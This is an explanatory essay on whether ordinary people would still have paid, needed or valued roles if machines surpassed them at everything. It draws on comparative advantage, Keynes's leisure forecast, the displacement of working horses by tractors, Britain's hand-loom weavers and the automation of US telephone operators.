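# Would ordinary people still have meaningful roles if machines surpassed them at everything?

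## The question and the terms it needs

Automation, the transfer of work from people to machines, has gone on for more than two centuries, but people have remained better than any machine at a wide range of tasks. AI companies are now trying to build systems that would end this advantage. If they succeed, machines will have what can be called superhuman capability, meaning that they perform all or nearly all economically useful tasks better than the best people. The question is whether ordinary people, the great majority who have no rare talent to sell and no large holding of shares to live on, would still have meaningful roles.

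"Meaningful" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about the answer often have different ones in mind. A *paid role* is work that pays a person enough to live on. A *needed role* is a contribution that other people would miss if it stopped, whether or not it is paid. A *valued activity* is something a person finds worth doing, even if nobody needs the result.

A retired nurse with a decent pension volunteers two mornings a week, driving kidney patients to hospital for dialysis. They would have trouble getting there without her, so her role is needed although it is unpaid. She is also learning the cello. She plays badly and nobody needs to hear it, but it is the part of the week she most looks forward to. She spent her last year at work compiling a report that no one read, so that role was paid but neither needed nor, as far as she could see, worth doing. A driverless taxi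 could take over the dialysis run, though the patients might miss her conversation, but machines would not make the cello any less worth learning.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point to retirees for much the same reason. Many retirees turn to care, learning, nature and civic life once a job no longer defines them. But the paper also raises the possibility that people who keep working beside better machines may come to feel socially useless. Any proposed future therefore raises three questions, and answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. Would anyone pay people a living wage? Would anyone miss their contribution? Would what they do still have a point for them?

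### How close the condition is

Forecasters sharply revised their predicted dates in the autumn of 2026. By then, AI systems had proved some famous open conjectures in mathematics and were doing a noticeable share of the work of improving AI itself. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that the developer Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

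That estimate was the biggest single influence on *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They now think that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring AI researchers that a company would choose, working without humans, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gathered other forecasts revised in the same weeks, including one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found plenty of sceptics.

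The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a more cautious figure. Its expert panel, which answered before METR published its estimate, gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some evidence suggests that such panels predict dates that are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short period for ranking forecasters, but the results favour the earlier dates.

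These forecasts fall short of superhuman capability because they don't cover physical work. Lifland and colleagues describe their milestone as the automation of all white-collar work, and the institute's definition excludes physical tasks. Laying bricks and lifting patients are economically useful too, so superhuman capability may come some time after the dates above.

### Tasks, jobs and comparative advantage

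Economists who study automation mostly analyse tasks. A task is one unit of work, such as taking blood, writing up notes or calming a frightened patient. A job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine can take over some of them without eliminating the job. Knowing which tasks machines can do is therefore not enough to predict which jobs will disappear. If machines surpassed people at every task, a list of what they could do would include everything and no longer be useful. The outcome would then depend on whether it made sense to use machines for everything they could do.

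The answer depends on a distinction from the theory of trade. A person has an *absolute advantage* in a task if they are more productive at it than others, and a *comparative advantage* if they give up less in other output to do it. Suppose that Lionel Messi, the footballer, were also the fastest knitter in the world. He would have the absolute advantage in both football and knitting. But to spend an afternoon knitting, he would have to give up an afternoon of football, which pays enormously, while an ordinary knitter who tried to play professionally would earn next to nothing. The *opportunity cost* of a task is the value of the best alternative use of the same time. Messi's opportunity cost of making a jumper is huge and the ordinary knitter's is tiny, so the ordinary knitter has the comparative advantage in jumpers, and Messi is better off buying jumpers than knitting them.

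The same reasoning works with a machine in Messi's place. Suppose that in one hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is far better at both. But in the time it takes to cook one meal, the machine could write five reports, while the person could write only half a report. If the person spends an hour cooking two meals, the machine has six more minutes for reports and writes ten more. If the person spends that hour writing instead, they add only one report. So total output is highest when the person cooks.

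The price of machine time also limits the person's wage in this example. The machine can make two meals in six minutes, so nobody who cares only about the meals will pay the person more for them than six minutes of machine time costs. The whole calculation assumes that machine time is scarce, so a machine that is cooking can't also be writing reports.

### Irrelevance, and two replies

The pessimistic claim is that human contribution becomes irrelevant. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, asks whether people will still have "a valued role" once AI exceeds them in almost every respect, but rejects the pessimistic answer. That answer rests on the premise that people contribute to one another's lives largely by performing tasks. Once a machine performs a task better and more cheaply, anyone who wants it done will use the machine. In earlier waves of automation, people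 who lost work could move to new tasks, but superhuman machines would be better at the new tasks too, so retraining would not help. People would lose their pay and, with it, the sense of being useful. O'Neill and colleagues add that job loss already brings harms beyond lost income, including poorer health, lower self-esteem, less involvement in the community, and more divorce and suicide.

One reply, based on comparative advantage, is that workers who are worse at everything can still be useful, just as a country that is less productive at everything can still be a useful trading partner. The United States could be more productive than Vietnam at making both robots and rice and still gain by making robots and buying rice. Similarly, as long as machines have other valuable things to do, total output rises if people take the tasks where the machines' lead is smallest. On this view, people would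 keep working in a world of superhuman machines even if nobody felt any loyalty to human workers.

The other reply is that people often care who did something as well as how well it was done. Some customers want a suit that a tailor cut by hand. Few would pay as much to watch two robots race as to watch an Olympic final. A dying person may want the company of someone who can feel some of what they feel, and a machine would not provide that even if it read their distress perfectly. In cases like these, the human is part of what the customer is buying, so a more capable machine is not a better version of the same product. The moral version of this reply is that certain acts, such as sentencing a defendant, should be left to humans however good the machine's record is.

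The two replies depend on different assumptions. Comparative advantage would keep people in work even if no customer cared who did the cooking, but only while machine time stayed scarce. A preference for human providers could keep people in work even if machine time were free, but that preference could change. Both replies are about being useful to someone else. They have little bearing on valued activities, which need no customer, and the worry about those activities has a separate history.

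### Keynes on the loss of purpose

The question's best-known source is an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Crafts (2021) writes in *The 15-Hour Week* that it began as an after-dinner talk for schoolboys. Keynes published it during a slump but asked readers to look a century ahead. He predicted that the standard of life in what he called progressive countries would by then be between four and eight times as high, provided there were no important wars and no important growth in population. He wrote that some human needs are relative, felt only as a wish to be above one's neighbours, and may never be satisfied, but that absolute needs could be. People would then turn their energies to other things, and three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would cover the remaining work. He also popularised the phrase "technological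 unemployment" for the job losses that follow when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he thought these losses would be temporary.

Keynes worried about what would happen if people won the struggle to subsist. Evolution had shaped them for that struggle, and without it they would be "deprived of [their] traditional purpose". He thought "with dread" of the ordinary person, with no special talents, who would have to fill the time. His evidence was thin. He cited well-off wives in England and America who no longer had necessary household work and had found nothing better to do, and the idle rich, most of whom he thought had failed badly at living without duties or ties. He was more hopeful about the long run. People would learn to live well with practice, and in the meantime nearly everyone would want a little work to stay contented. He added that it would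 remain reasonable to pursue other people's economic good after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue one's own, which comes close to saying that needed roles would outlast paid ones.

The people in Keynes's essay cut their hours because they have enough, not because machines have surpassed them. He supposed that farming, mining and manufacture would still take about a quarter of the customary human effort, and he proposed a short working day as a remedy for the restlessness he feared. If machines did that remaining work better too, the short working day might be a pretence.

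Keynes's prediction about income has held up well. British output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, by Crafts's figures, and Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* gives a sixfold rise in Swiss real income per person since 1930. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found that the United States was on track for eightfold growth in output per person. The typical American family's income grew more slowly between 1947 and 2012, at a rate that would multiply it about three and a half times in a century, just below Keynes's range.

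Keynes greatly overestimated how far working hours would fall. His fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. Crafts reports that the average British worker put in 2,417 hours in 1931 and 1,641 in 2011, a fall of about a third, whereas Keynes had expected two thirds. A separate series, FRED's *Average Annual Hours Worked by Persons Engaged for United Kingdom* (2026), gives 1,519 hours for 2011 and 1,523 for 2023, so the decline seems to have stopped. In the United States the full-time week shrank from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970 and then stayed about the same. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) estimates that working hours worldwide have fallen by 34 per cent since 1800, with 35 to 40 per cent of the gain in productivity going into shorter hours and the rest into more production.

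Friedman argues that inequality kept people from taking more of the gain as free time. American hours stopped falling in the early 1970s, just when the growth of median family income dropped from 2.8 per cent a year to almost nothing, so most families never became rich enough to face the choice that Keynes had imagined. The timing is suggestive, though it comes from only one country. Crafts argues instead that people did take the time, but at the end of their lives. A British man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 in 2011. His expected lifetime hours of leisure and unpaid work rose by 60 per cent, more than a reasonable reconstruction of Keynes's forecast would give, and about two thirds of the extra hours fell in retirement. Saving for longer retirements is one reason people kept working full weeks until they retired.

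Retirement is therefore the closest that large numbers of ordinary people have come to Keynes's age of leisure, and it has not brought the general nervous breakdown he feared. In British surveys from 2011 to 2015, average life satisfaction was about 7.8 out of 10 at 65 and 7.7 at 85, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. But those pensioners had worked for decades, and most could feel that they had earned their rest. We cannot tell from surveys of pensioners how a person of 25 would fare with the same free time and no such history.

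## Working horses, 1910 to 1960

American horses had more work than ever after a century and a half of new transport technology. In the early twentieth century, they began to compete with a machine that was better at everything. Within fifty years, farms and cities had almost stopped using horses, even though, in theory, comparative advantage keeps a worker useful beside such a machine.

When canal building expanded in England around 1750, a horse on a towpath could move about fifty times the load it could pull in a cart. Demand for horses still held up, because cheap carriage made it worth sending goods that nobody had bothered to send before. Some observers had expected the country to need far fewer horses.

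Railways competed with horses more directly. In early 1830, before the railway opened, twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. By 1833 only one was left. But passengers and freight still had to get from the station to the door. Horses did that local work, which grew with the railways, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The United States had a similar boom. It had more than 21 million horses and mules by 1900, several times as many as in 1840, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The "lump of labour fallacy" is economists' term for the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so any work a machine does leaves less for everyone else. Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine someone in the early 1900s dismissing worries about the engine as a "lump of equine labor fallacy". The previous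 century's record would have supported this view.

### The engine

Railways replaced horses for long-distance transport but not for other work. Petrol engines could also do local haulage, and they replaced horses in cities first. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the number of American horses off farms at 3.45 million in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

Farm horses lasted longer because early tractors were huge and could plough and harrow but not weed between the rows of a growing crop. The Farmall, released in 1924, could also weed, and from 1932 rubber tyres made tractors much more useful for hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

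Published horse counts differ because some include mules, young animals or city horses and others don't. Olmstead and Rhode's figure for horses and mules of all ages on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The number of animals old enough to work (three years and over) peaked at 20.7 million in 1923. By 1960 fewer than 3 million draft animals were left on farms, 85 to 90 per cent below either peak.

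As late as 1940, 53 per cent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5 per cent had a tractor and no animals. Yet breeders had lost confidence in the future demand for horses nearly twenty years earlier. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio they are tempted to call "Dobbin's q", after the "Tobin's q" of finance. The ratio dropped sharply in the early 1920s, and breeding dropped with it. By about 1930 breeders were producing only half the foals needed to keep numbers steady.

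Horses disappeared mainly because farmers did not replace them with new horses. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 per cent. Many farmers were attached to their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor.

### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought that machines would replace human workers as they had replaced horses. He made the comparison in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) and again in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that steam power had replaced muscle but left people to guide the machines, which made their mental work more valuable and pushed wages up for two hundred years. Computers,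 he said, were now taking over the mental work as well.

Many economists replied that workers who lost a job in one industry would find one in another. Leontief answered that this was no more certain than that horses would find new uses after losing their jobs in transport and farming. He also did not think workers could save themselves by accepting lower pay. A farmer could put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats, but tractors would keep improving and horses needed a minimum amount of food. He expected wages and labour's share of national income to start falling. He thought creative imagination was the one human faculty machines could not replace, but this would offer ordinary workers little protection, since he also thought that only a few outstanding people had imagination that the wider world would value.

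For a while Leontief seemed to be right. American unemployment was above 10 per cent from September 1982 to June 1983, and in a 1982 essay he described a "chronic increase" from one business cycle to the next. The increase then stopped. On his blog Conversable Economist, the economist Timothy Taylor lists several later periods when unemployment was 5.5 per cent or lower. Brookings' *Automation won't bring an apocalypse* reports that the United States added 54 million net new jobs between 1980 and 2016, and that the ratio of jobs to workers rose. Leontief's own modelling was less gloomy than his comparison. In a 1986 book, he and Duchin concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

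His predictions about pay were somewhat more accurate. He had feared that the real wage of the typical American worker would fall, and although it did not, for decades it rose little above its 1979 level. Taylor credits him with foreseeing that the gains would be unequal. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) suggests that labour's share of income may now be falling while demand for labour is still growing, because total income is growing faster than labour's share is shrinking.

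Leontief was wrong about the forty years after he wrote, but that doesn't refute his comparison of workers to horses. The computers of 1983 could replace only some kinds of mental work, much as railways could replace long-distance coaches but not the carts at the station. By 1900, horses had also been in demand for far longer than forty years, and machines still went on to replace them.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

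The horse's fate is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, though it can look like a counterexample. Suppose a farmer has one horse and one tractor. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The farmer has 3 acres to plough each day and can hire out the horse and tractor for haulage when they aren't ploughing.

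The horse could haul 5 ton-miles in the time it takes to plough an acre, and the tractor could haul 10. The horse therefore has the comparative advantage in ploughing, although the tractor ploughs five times as fast. If the tractor ploughs all 3 acres, it needs three fifths of the day and can haul 20 ton-miles in the time left. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor finishes the other two in two fifths of the day and can haul 30. The horse's ploughing thus adds 10 ton-miles to the day's haulage, whereas a day of hauling would have added only 5.

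But a horse eats every day, and it needs a stable and someone to look after it. The farmer will keep it only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than its upkeep. Say the upkeep is 80 cents a day. If haulage pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns a dollar a day and the farmer gains 20 cents, but at 6 cents a ton-mile it earns only 60 cents and he loses 20. A worker's *upkeep threshold* is the least it must produce to cover the cost of keeping it. The horse's threshold here is 80 cents a day, and it falls below that once haulage pays less than 8 cents a ton-mile.

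The horse still ploughs its acre a day and still has the comparative advantage in ploughing. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul 10 ton-miles, and that would be true even if the tractor were twice as good at both tasks. But those ton-miles are worth less as tractors get cheaper. If anyone can run a tractor for $5 a day, competition will push the price of haulage down to about 10 cents a ton-mile. At $3 a day, the price will be about 6 cents. Either way, the horse's day is worth a fifth of the tractor's, because the tractor could plough the same acre in a fifth of a day. If tractors become cheap enough, a fifth of a tractor-day will cost less than keeping any horse. In an economy where computers could do all the work, the cost of computing capacity would cap human wages in the same way.

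Comparative advantage implies that, as long as tractor time is scarce, total output is higher with the horse ploughing than standing idle. It does not guarantee that the extra output will cover the cost of keeping the horse. Likewise, it implies that people would still have something useful to do, but not that they would earn enough to live on.

This gap is easy to miss in examples of trade between countries. The Vietnamese are there whether or not they trade with the United States, but a farmer with a horse has to decide whether to keep it.

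### Why cheaper feed did not save the horse

Tractors lowered the price of both the horse's work and its food. A farm horse ate the produce of about 3 acres of cropland a year, and farm draft animals consumed roughly 22 per cent of American cropland's output between 1880 and 1920. As tractors replaced these animals, demand for feed fell. Hay lost about half its value between 1910 and 1930, and by 1925 the real price of a grown horse was less than half its 1915 level.

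Olmstead and Rhode point out that by lowering horse prices, the tractor made its main rival more competitive, at least for a time. This happened even where there were hardly any tractors. In the East South Central states, from Kentucky down to Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices had halved since 1920 because engines were displacing horses on northern farms and in cities. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part-exchange to the South. With horses so cheap, southern farmers had less reason to switch to tractors.

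Horses ploughed as well as ever and ate for half the price, but they stopped being worth keeping, most likely because the other costs of using them did not fall with the price of hay. Horses also needed stabling, harness, veterinary care and a great deal of human time. Department of Agriculture figures that Olmstead and Rhode cite imply that Americans spent about 1.5 billion hours a year looking after farm draft animals around 1920, or roughly 60 hours per animal. A horse also needed someone walking or riding behind it all day. In the worked example, ploughing an acre takes a whole day of a person's time with the horse and a fifth of a day with the tractor. Tractors did not make an hour of that person's time cheaper. If anything, it became more expensive, since farm wages rose relative to the cost of tractors and fuel.

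Leaving the driver aside, suppose that the 80 cents of daily upkeep was 50 cents for feed and 30 cents for everything else. If the price of feed halves, upkeep falls to 55 cents. But if the price of haulage also halves, from 10 cents to 5, the horse brings in only 50 cents, which is less than its upkeep, even though feed and haulage fell in price at the same rate. The split is invented, but any split gives the same result if both prices fall far enough and some of the other costs stay fixed.

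People have costs of this kind too. Robots could make food and clothing very cheap without creating more land where people want to live. The hope in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, which discusses whether "peak human" might follow "peak horse", is that machines will reduce the price of goods faster than they reduce the value of the typical worker's labour. That is a more reasonable hope for people than it was for horses. A tractor could not build a stable or treat a lame horse, but machines with superhuman capability could build houses and practise medicine, so they might lower far more of the cost of living. It is uncertain whether that cost would fall faster than wages.

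### How people differ from horses

Many economists think the comparison between horses and human workers fails. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015), a much-quoted case for optimism, argues that comparative advantage will leave most workers with useful tasks even when robots are considerably more capable, and that it is "nonsensical" to imagine machines with both an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything. The arithmetic is right. If a tractor gives up less ploughing than a horse does for each load it hauls, it must give up more hauling for each acre it ploughs, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. But a useful task may not pay a living wage, and horses could still do useful work when farmers sold them.

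Mokyr and colleagues partly concede the point, since they think some workers' wages may need topping up through redistribution. They also argue, without relying on comparative advantage, that new products will keep creating occupations nobody predicted, as they always have. But they think the Luddites' fears did not come true because the machines of the time could replace only a limited number of human activities, and they find it "frighteningly plausible" that artificial intelligence will remove much of that limit. Their argument is therefore weaker for machines with superhuman capability than for machines like the railway, which leave people plenty to do.

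People can learn new work, and so far this has protected wages. The tractor displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had cut the need for farm labour by about 1.7 million workers. Unlike horses, farmhands could look for jobs in factories or offices. But retraining only works if there are jobs that machines can't do as well for less money. In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee were confident that such jobs would remain for the decade to 2025, because people had more common sense than computers and better hands than robots.

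Another difference is that people, unlike horses, are customers. This supports wages only if customers want a human to do the work. Higher demand is not enough, as Americans buy far more transport than they did in 1900 and horses supply almost none of it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this preference for humans the strongest reason to expect that human labour will last. Economic Forces adds that people have tended to spend what they save on automated goods on labour-intensive services, a source of work that horses lacked, though its deliberately harsh example leaves labour only 4.5 per cent of spending. Horses did eventually find a smaller role. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States, about a fifth of the 1918 farm total, and owners kept nearly all of them for recreation.

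Owning property protects people even when their wages don't grow. Taylor quotes Leontief's example of a prosperous Iowa farm. Over fifty years of mechanisation, the family's income from labour had barely grown and might even have shrunk, but the family was much richer because it owned the machines. Taylor objects that about nine in ten of the neighbours had left farming by then. Most people are in the neighbours' position. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of the wealth.

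That leaves politics. Leontief wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. Voters can protect wages by setting a minimum wage or keeping machines out of certain jobs. But in the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, Leontief warned that raising wages to make up for shorter hours would only make employers buy machines sooner. He preferred to leave wages to the market, share out the remaining work through shorter weeks and earlier retirement, and supplement people's incomes with public transfers. He joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget. Those horses would have been provided for but had no work, and people living on transfers could be in much the same position.

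Leontief did not think this would do them any harm. Keynes had pointed to the failures of the idle rich, but Leontief looked at the upper classes of Victorian England and saw people who hunted, went into politics, or produced some of the world's greatest poetry and science. But those people also had servants, estates and a secure place at the top of society, which a laid-off clerk living on government payments would not have.

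## Hand-loom weavers and telephone operators

Unlike a horse, a person who loses a job can look for another. Two occupations that machines almost completely eliminated give some idea of how much that helps: weaving cotton by hand in Britain and connecting telephone calls by hand in the United States. In both cases, people could still find work in the wider economy, but many of the weavers and operators ended up poorer or out of work.

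### The weavers

The first textile machines were good for weavers. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines made yarn so cheap that clothmakers needed many more people to weave it. MIT Stone Center's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work* describes the hand-loom weavers of those years as relatively well paid. They worked at home or in small workshops and chose their own hours. Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of Britain's national income in the early 1780s to at least 7 per cent by 1813.

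Then their pay collapsed. The statistician G. H. Wood published estimates in 1910 that the average cotton weaver on a hand loom earned about 20 shillings a week in 1806, 8 in 1820 and 6 in the early 1830s. Cheaper food made up for only a small part of the loss. Yet the number of weavers kept rising, from about 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in the 1820s. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and many of the newcomers, among them Irish migrants and discharged soldiers, had no better work to go to.

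The Stone Center blames the power loom, which it says spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820. The dates don't quite fit, because Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and weavers were already asking Parliament for help in 1808. In 1827 Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration described the move from hand looms to power looms as "still in gradual but certain progress". The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), argued that pay first fell because the trade was overcrowded and had lost its old customs and legal protections, which left employers free to undercut one another.

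The power loom ruled out a recovery. Once mills could make the same cloth cheaply, nobody would pay a hand weaver more for it than the mill charged, just as nobody would pay more for a horse's haulage than for a tractor's. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2018), adds that the high pay of the weavers' good years helped bring about the power loom by making it worth developing.

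Weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage. In May 1808, George Rose sought leave to bring in a bill to limit the fall in their earnings, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Rose did not believe in minimum wages, but he told the House that the masters wanted the bill as well as the men. Employers had reason to want it, because a legal minimum would have stopped rivals from undercutting them. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes an 1808 witness who testified that the smaller manufacturers in his town had generally petitioned for a minimum and that very few objected.

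Opponents of a legal minimum wage objected on principle. When Lancashire weavers petitioned again in 1809, Davies Giddy told the Commons that fixing the price of labour by law was "the most ruinous principle" any country could adopt, as Hansard records. Parliament rejected one proposal after another while many weavers were close to starving, according to a review of Thompson's book in The New York Review of Books. A minimum wage might have helped before 1815, when few mills had power looms. After that, it would probably have sped up the switch to machines. Leontief later gave the same warning about raising wages in general.

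In 1834 the MP John Maxwell asked for an inquiry into the distress of 500,000 hand-loom weavers, according to Hansard. That figure must include weavers of wool, linen and silk. Three years later John Fielden told the Commons about a survey of weavers' homes in Manchester. According to Hansard, the survey covered 876 families, with 3,274 members, who lived on the income from 1,740 looms. With about two looms to a family, wives and children must often have been weaving too.

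By Wood's count, the number of cotton hand-loom weavers fell to 123,000 in 1840, 43,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. The trade took more than thirty years to disappear after its peak, and more than fifty after its pay began to fall. A boy who learned to weave in 1805, when the pay was good, could have spent his whole working life in the trade as it declined.

### What the weavers lost besides pay

Thompson thought the weavers lost their standing and independence as well as their income. A weaver at home could stop to dig the garden and make up the time by working late, while a mill hand started when the bell rang and worked under an overseer. Acemoglu and Johnson discuss this part of Thompson's argument in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). They also note that the economist David Ricardo at first expected machinery to help workers but changed his mind, probably because of what he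 saw happening in textiles.

Duncan Bythell's *The Handloom Weavers* (1969) is less bleak. Bythell argued that cotton weaving was mostly a low-skilled trade, that many weavers were women, children or part-time workers, and that most weavers in Lancashire found other work fairly quickly as the mills grew. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bythell is most convincing about people who were young or only half committed to the trade, and Thompson about grown men with no other trade.

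Some of these men stayed at the loom for less than a mill would have paid them, which suggests they valued working at home for its own sake. Not every man had the choice, though, because mills preferred to hire women and teenagers for the power looms. Many kept a paid role in name only, because they needed poor relief or their children's mill wages to live. In the terms of the previous section, these weavers had fallen below their upkeep threshold but were still working.

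### Cheaper cloth and more jobs

Textile employment as a whole grew. British cotton mills had about 450,000 workers in 1861, including spinners, nearly twice the number of hand-loom weavers at their peak. The economist James Bessen found the same pattern in the United States. In *Learning by Doing* (2015), he estimates that machines took over more than 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth over the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers grew about fourfold between 1830 and 1900.

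His explanation is that cloth had been so expensive that most people owned very few clothes. As the price fell, they bought so much more that for decades the mills needed extra weavers, even though each yard took a fiftieth of the work. Once people had as many clothes as they wanted, further price cuts no longer raised sales enough to offset the work saved, and employment in the industry shrank in the twentieth century.

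This is a good reason not to assume that a machine that does most of a job will reduce the number of people doing it. But the growth in jobs depended on the 2 per cent of the labour that machines had not taken over. Workers still had to tie broken threads and change the shuttles, and a mill needed more of them as it ran more looms. If machines had done that work too, the mills could have sold any amount of cloth without hiring anyone.

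### The telephone operators

In 1920 an American who picked up the telephone usually spoke to an operator, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The operator was nearly always a young white woman. AT&T, which ran most American telephones, was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, calculate that about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. Turnover was so high that perhaps one in seven of those born around 1900 did the job at some point.

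Telephone operating was a good job by the standards of the time. AT&T looked for high-school graduates who had a pleasant voice and quick hands and who stayed calm with irritable customers. Former operators remembered the work as better paid and more sociable than factory work. Black women could not get the job until after 1940.

Switching calls by hand became harder as the network grew, because each new subscriber might call, or be called by, every existing one. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began to recommend machines for the largest cities. Subscribers got rotary-dial telephones. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where machinery completed the connection without an operator. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the change itself, called a cutover, took a few minutes. In smaller cities, a cutover usually converted all the telephones at once.

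Similar places switched to the dial at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't get it until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used such gaps to estimate the dial's effect on the job market. They took the switch dates from AT&T's archives and local newspapers, and combined them with complete census records for 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

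They used an event study, which lines cities up by the number of years before or after their own cutover and compares the changes in each city with those over the same period in cities of similar size that had not cut over. Young women's employment, marriage and schooling had followed similar trends in both groups in the decades before the cutovers, so differences that appeared afterwards were probably due to the cutovers. This conclusion is more plausible because AT&T mechanised to handle its growing network, not because operators were hard to find in places with plenty of other jobs.

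After a cutover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately and permanently fell by 50 to 80 per cent. This removed nearly 2 per cent of all the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in the city. One of the most common first jobs had almost disappeared for the next group of school-leavers.

Yet these later cohorts were about as likely to have a job as earlier ones. The estimated change in their employment rate is 0.03 percentage points, on an average of about 40 per cent. The estimate makes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs unlikely, but it is not precise enough to rule one out completely.

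Young women found work in other occupations instead. After a cutover, about 1.5 fewer out of every 100 working young women were operators, while about 0.8 more worked in restaurants, 0.5 more were typists or secretaries, and 0.1 more worked in beauty parlours. Women in their early twenties tended to get the office jobs, which paid about as well as operator jobs. Those under 21 more often went into restaurants, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell overall, though their wage data are too rough to rule out a change of 10 per cent either way.

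### Serving operators and places that did not recover

Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed more than 27,000 of them from one census to the next, ten years later, and compared each one with working women of about the same age and family situation from the same neighbourhood. Historians who trace people between censuses usually follow only men, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross were able to trace women by using FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach old records to their ancestors.

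Operators whose city changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Few had found switchboard work at a hotel or another firm, or a different job in the telephone industry. Those who were over 25 when the decade began were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. About one in ten of those still working had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change. Many women left paid work in their twenties anyway, which reduced the average effects, and the loss fell mainly on the minority who had made a career of operating.

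A smaller survey from the time fits these results. The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor followed up 78 displaced operators a year later and found 18 back with the telephone company and 33 in other industries, leaving 27 in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a while and then earned less. In the 2020 version of their paper, Feigenbaum and Gross contrast these findings with Bessen's and conclude that automation is "not entirely benign" for the people whose work it takes over.

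Replacement jobs did not appear everywhere. In the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after a cutover, and it fell more where the slump was worse. Young women also did badly in cities that depended on manufacturing. Factories there mostly hired men, so fewer employers were likely to create new work for women who might otherwise have become operators. Whether later cohorts did well therefore depended on whether local employers had both the money to hire them and work for them to do.

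### Why new work appeared

The dial did not create the new jobs directly. Telephone companies usually raised their charges at a cutover, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, so customers had no windfall to spend on hiring. Young women's share of office and restaurant jobs stayed the same, so they were not pushing other groups out of that work. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that electricity or motor vehicles had arrived in the same places at the same time.

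They think that employers found new uses for women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in work for typists and secretaries came from local industries that had not employed them before. A doctor who had always written up his own notes, for example, might now hire a medical stenographer. The 2020 version also reports that newspaper advertisements for such jobs increased after cutovers.

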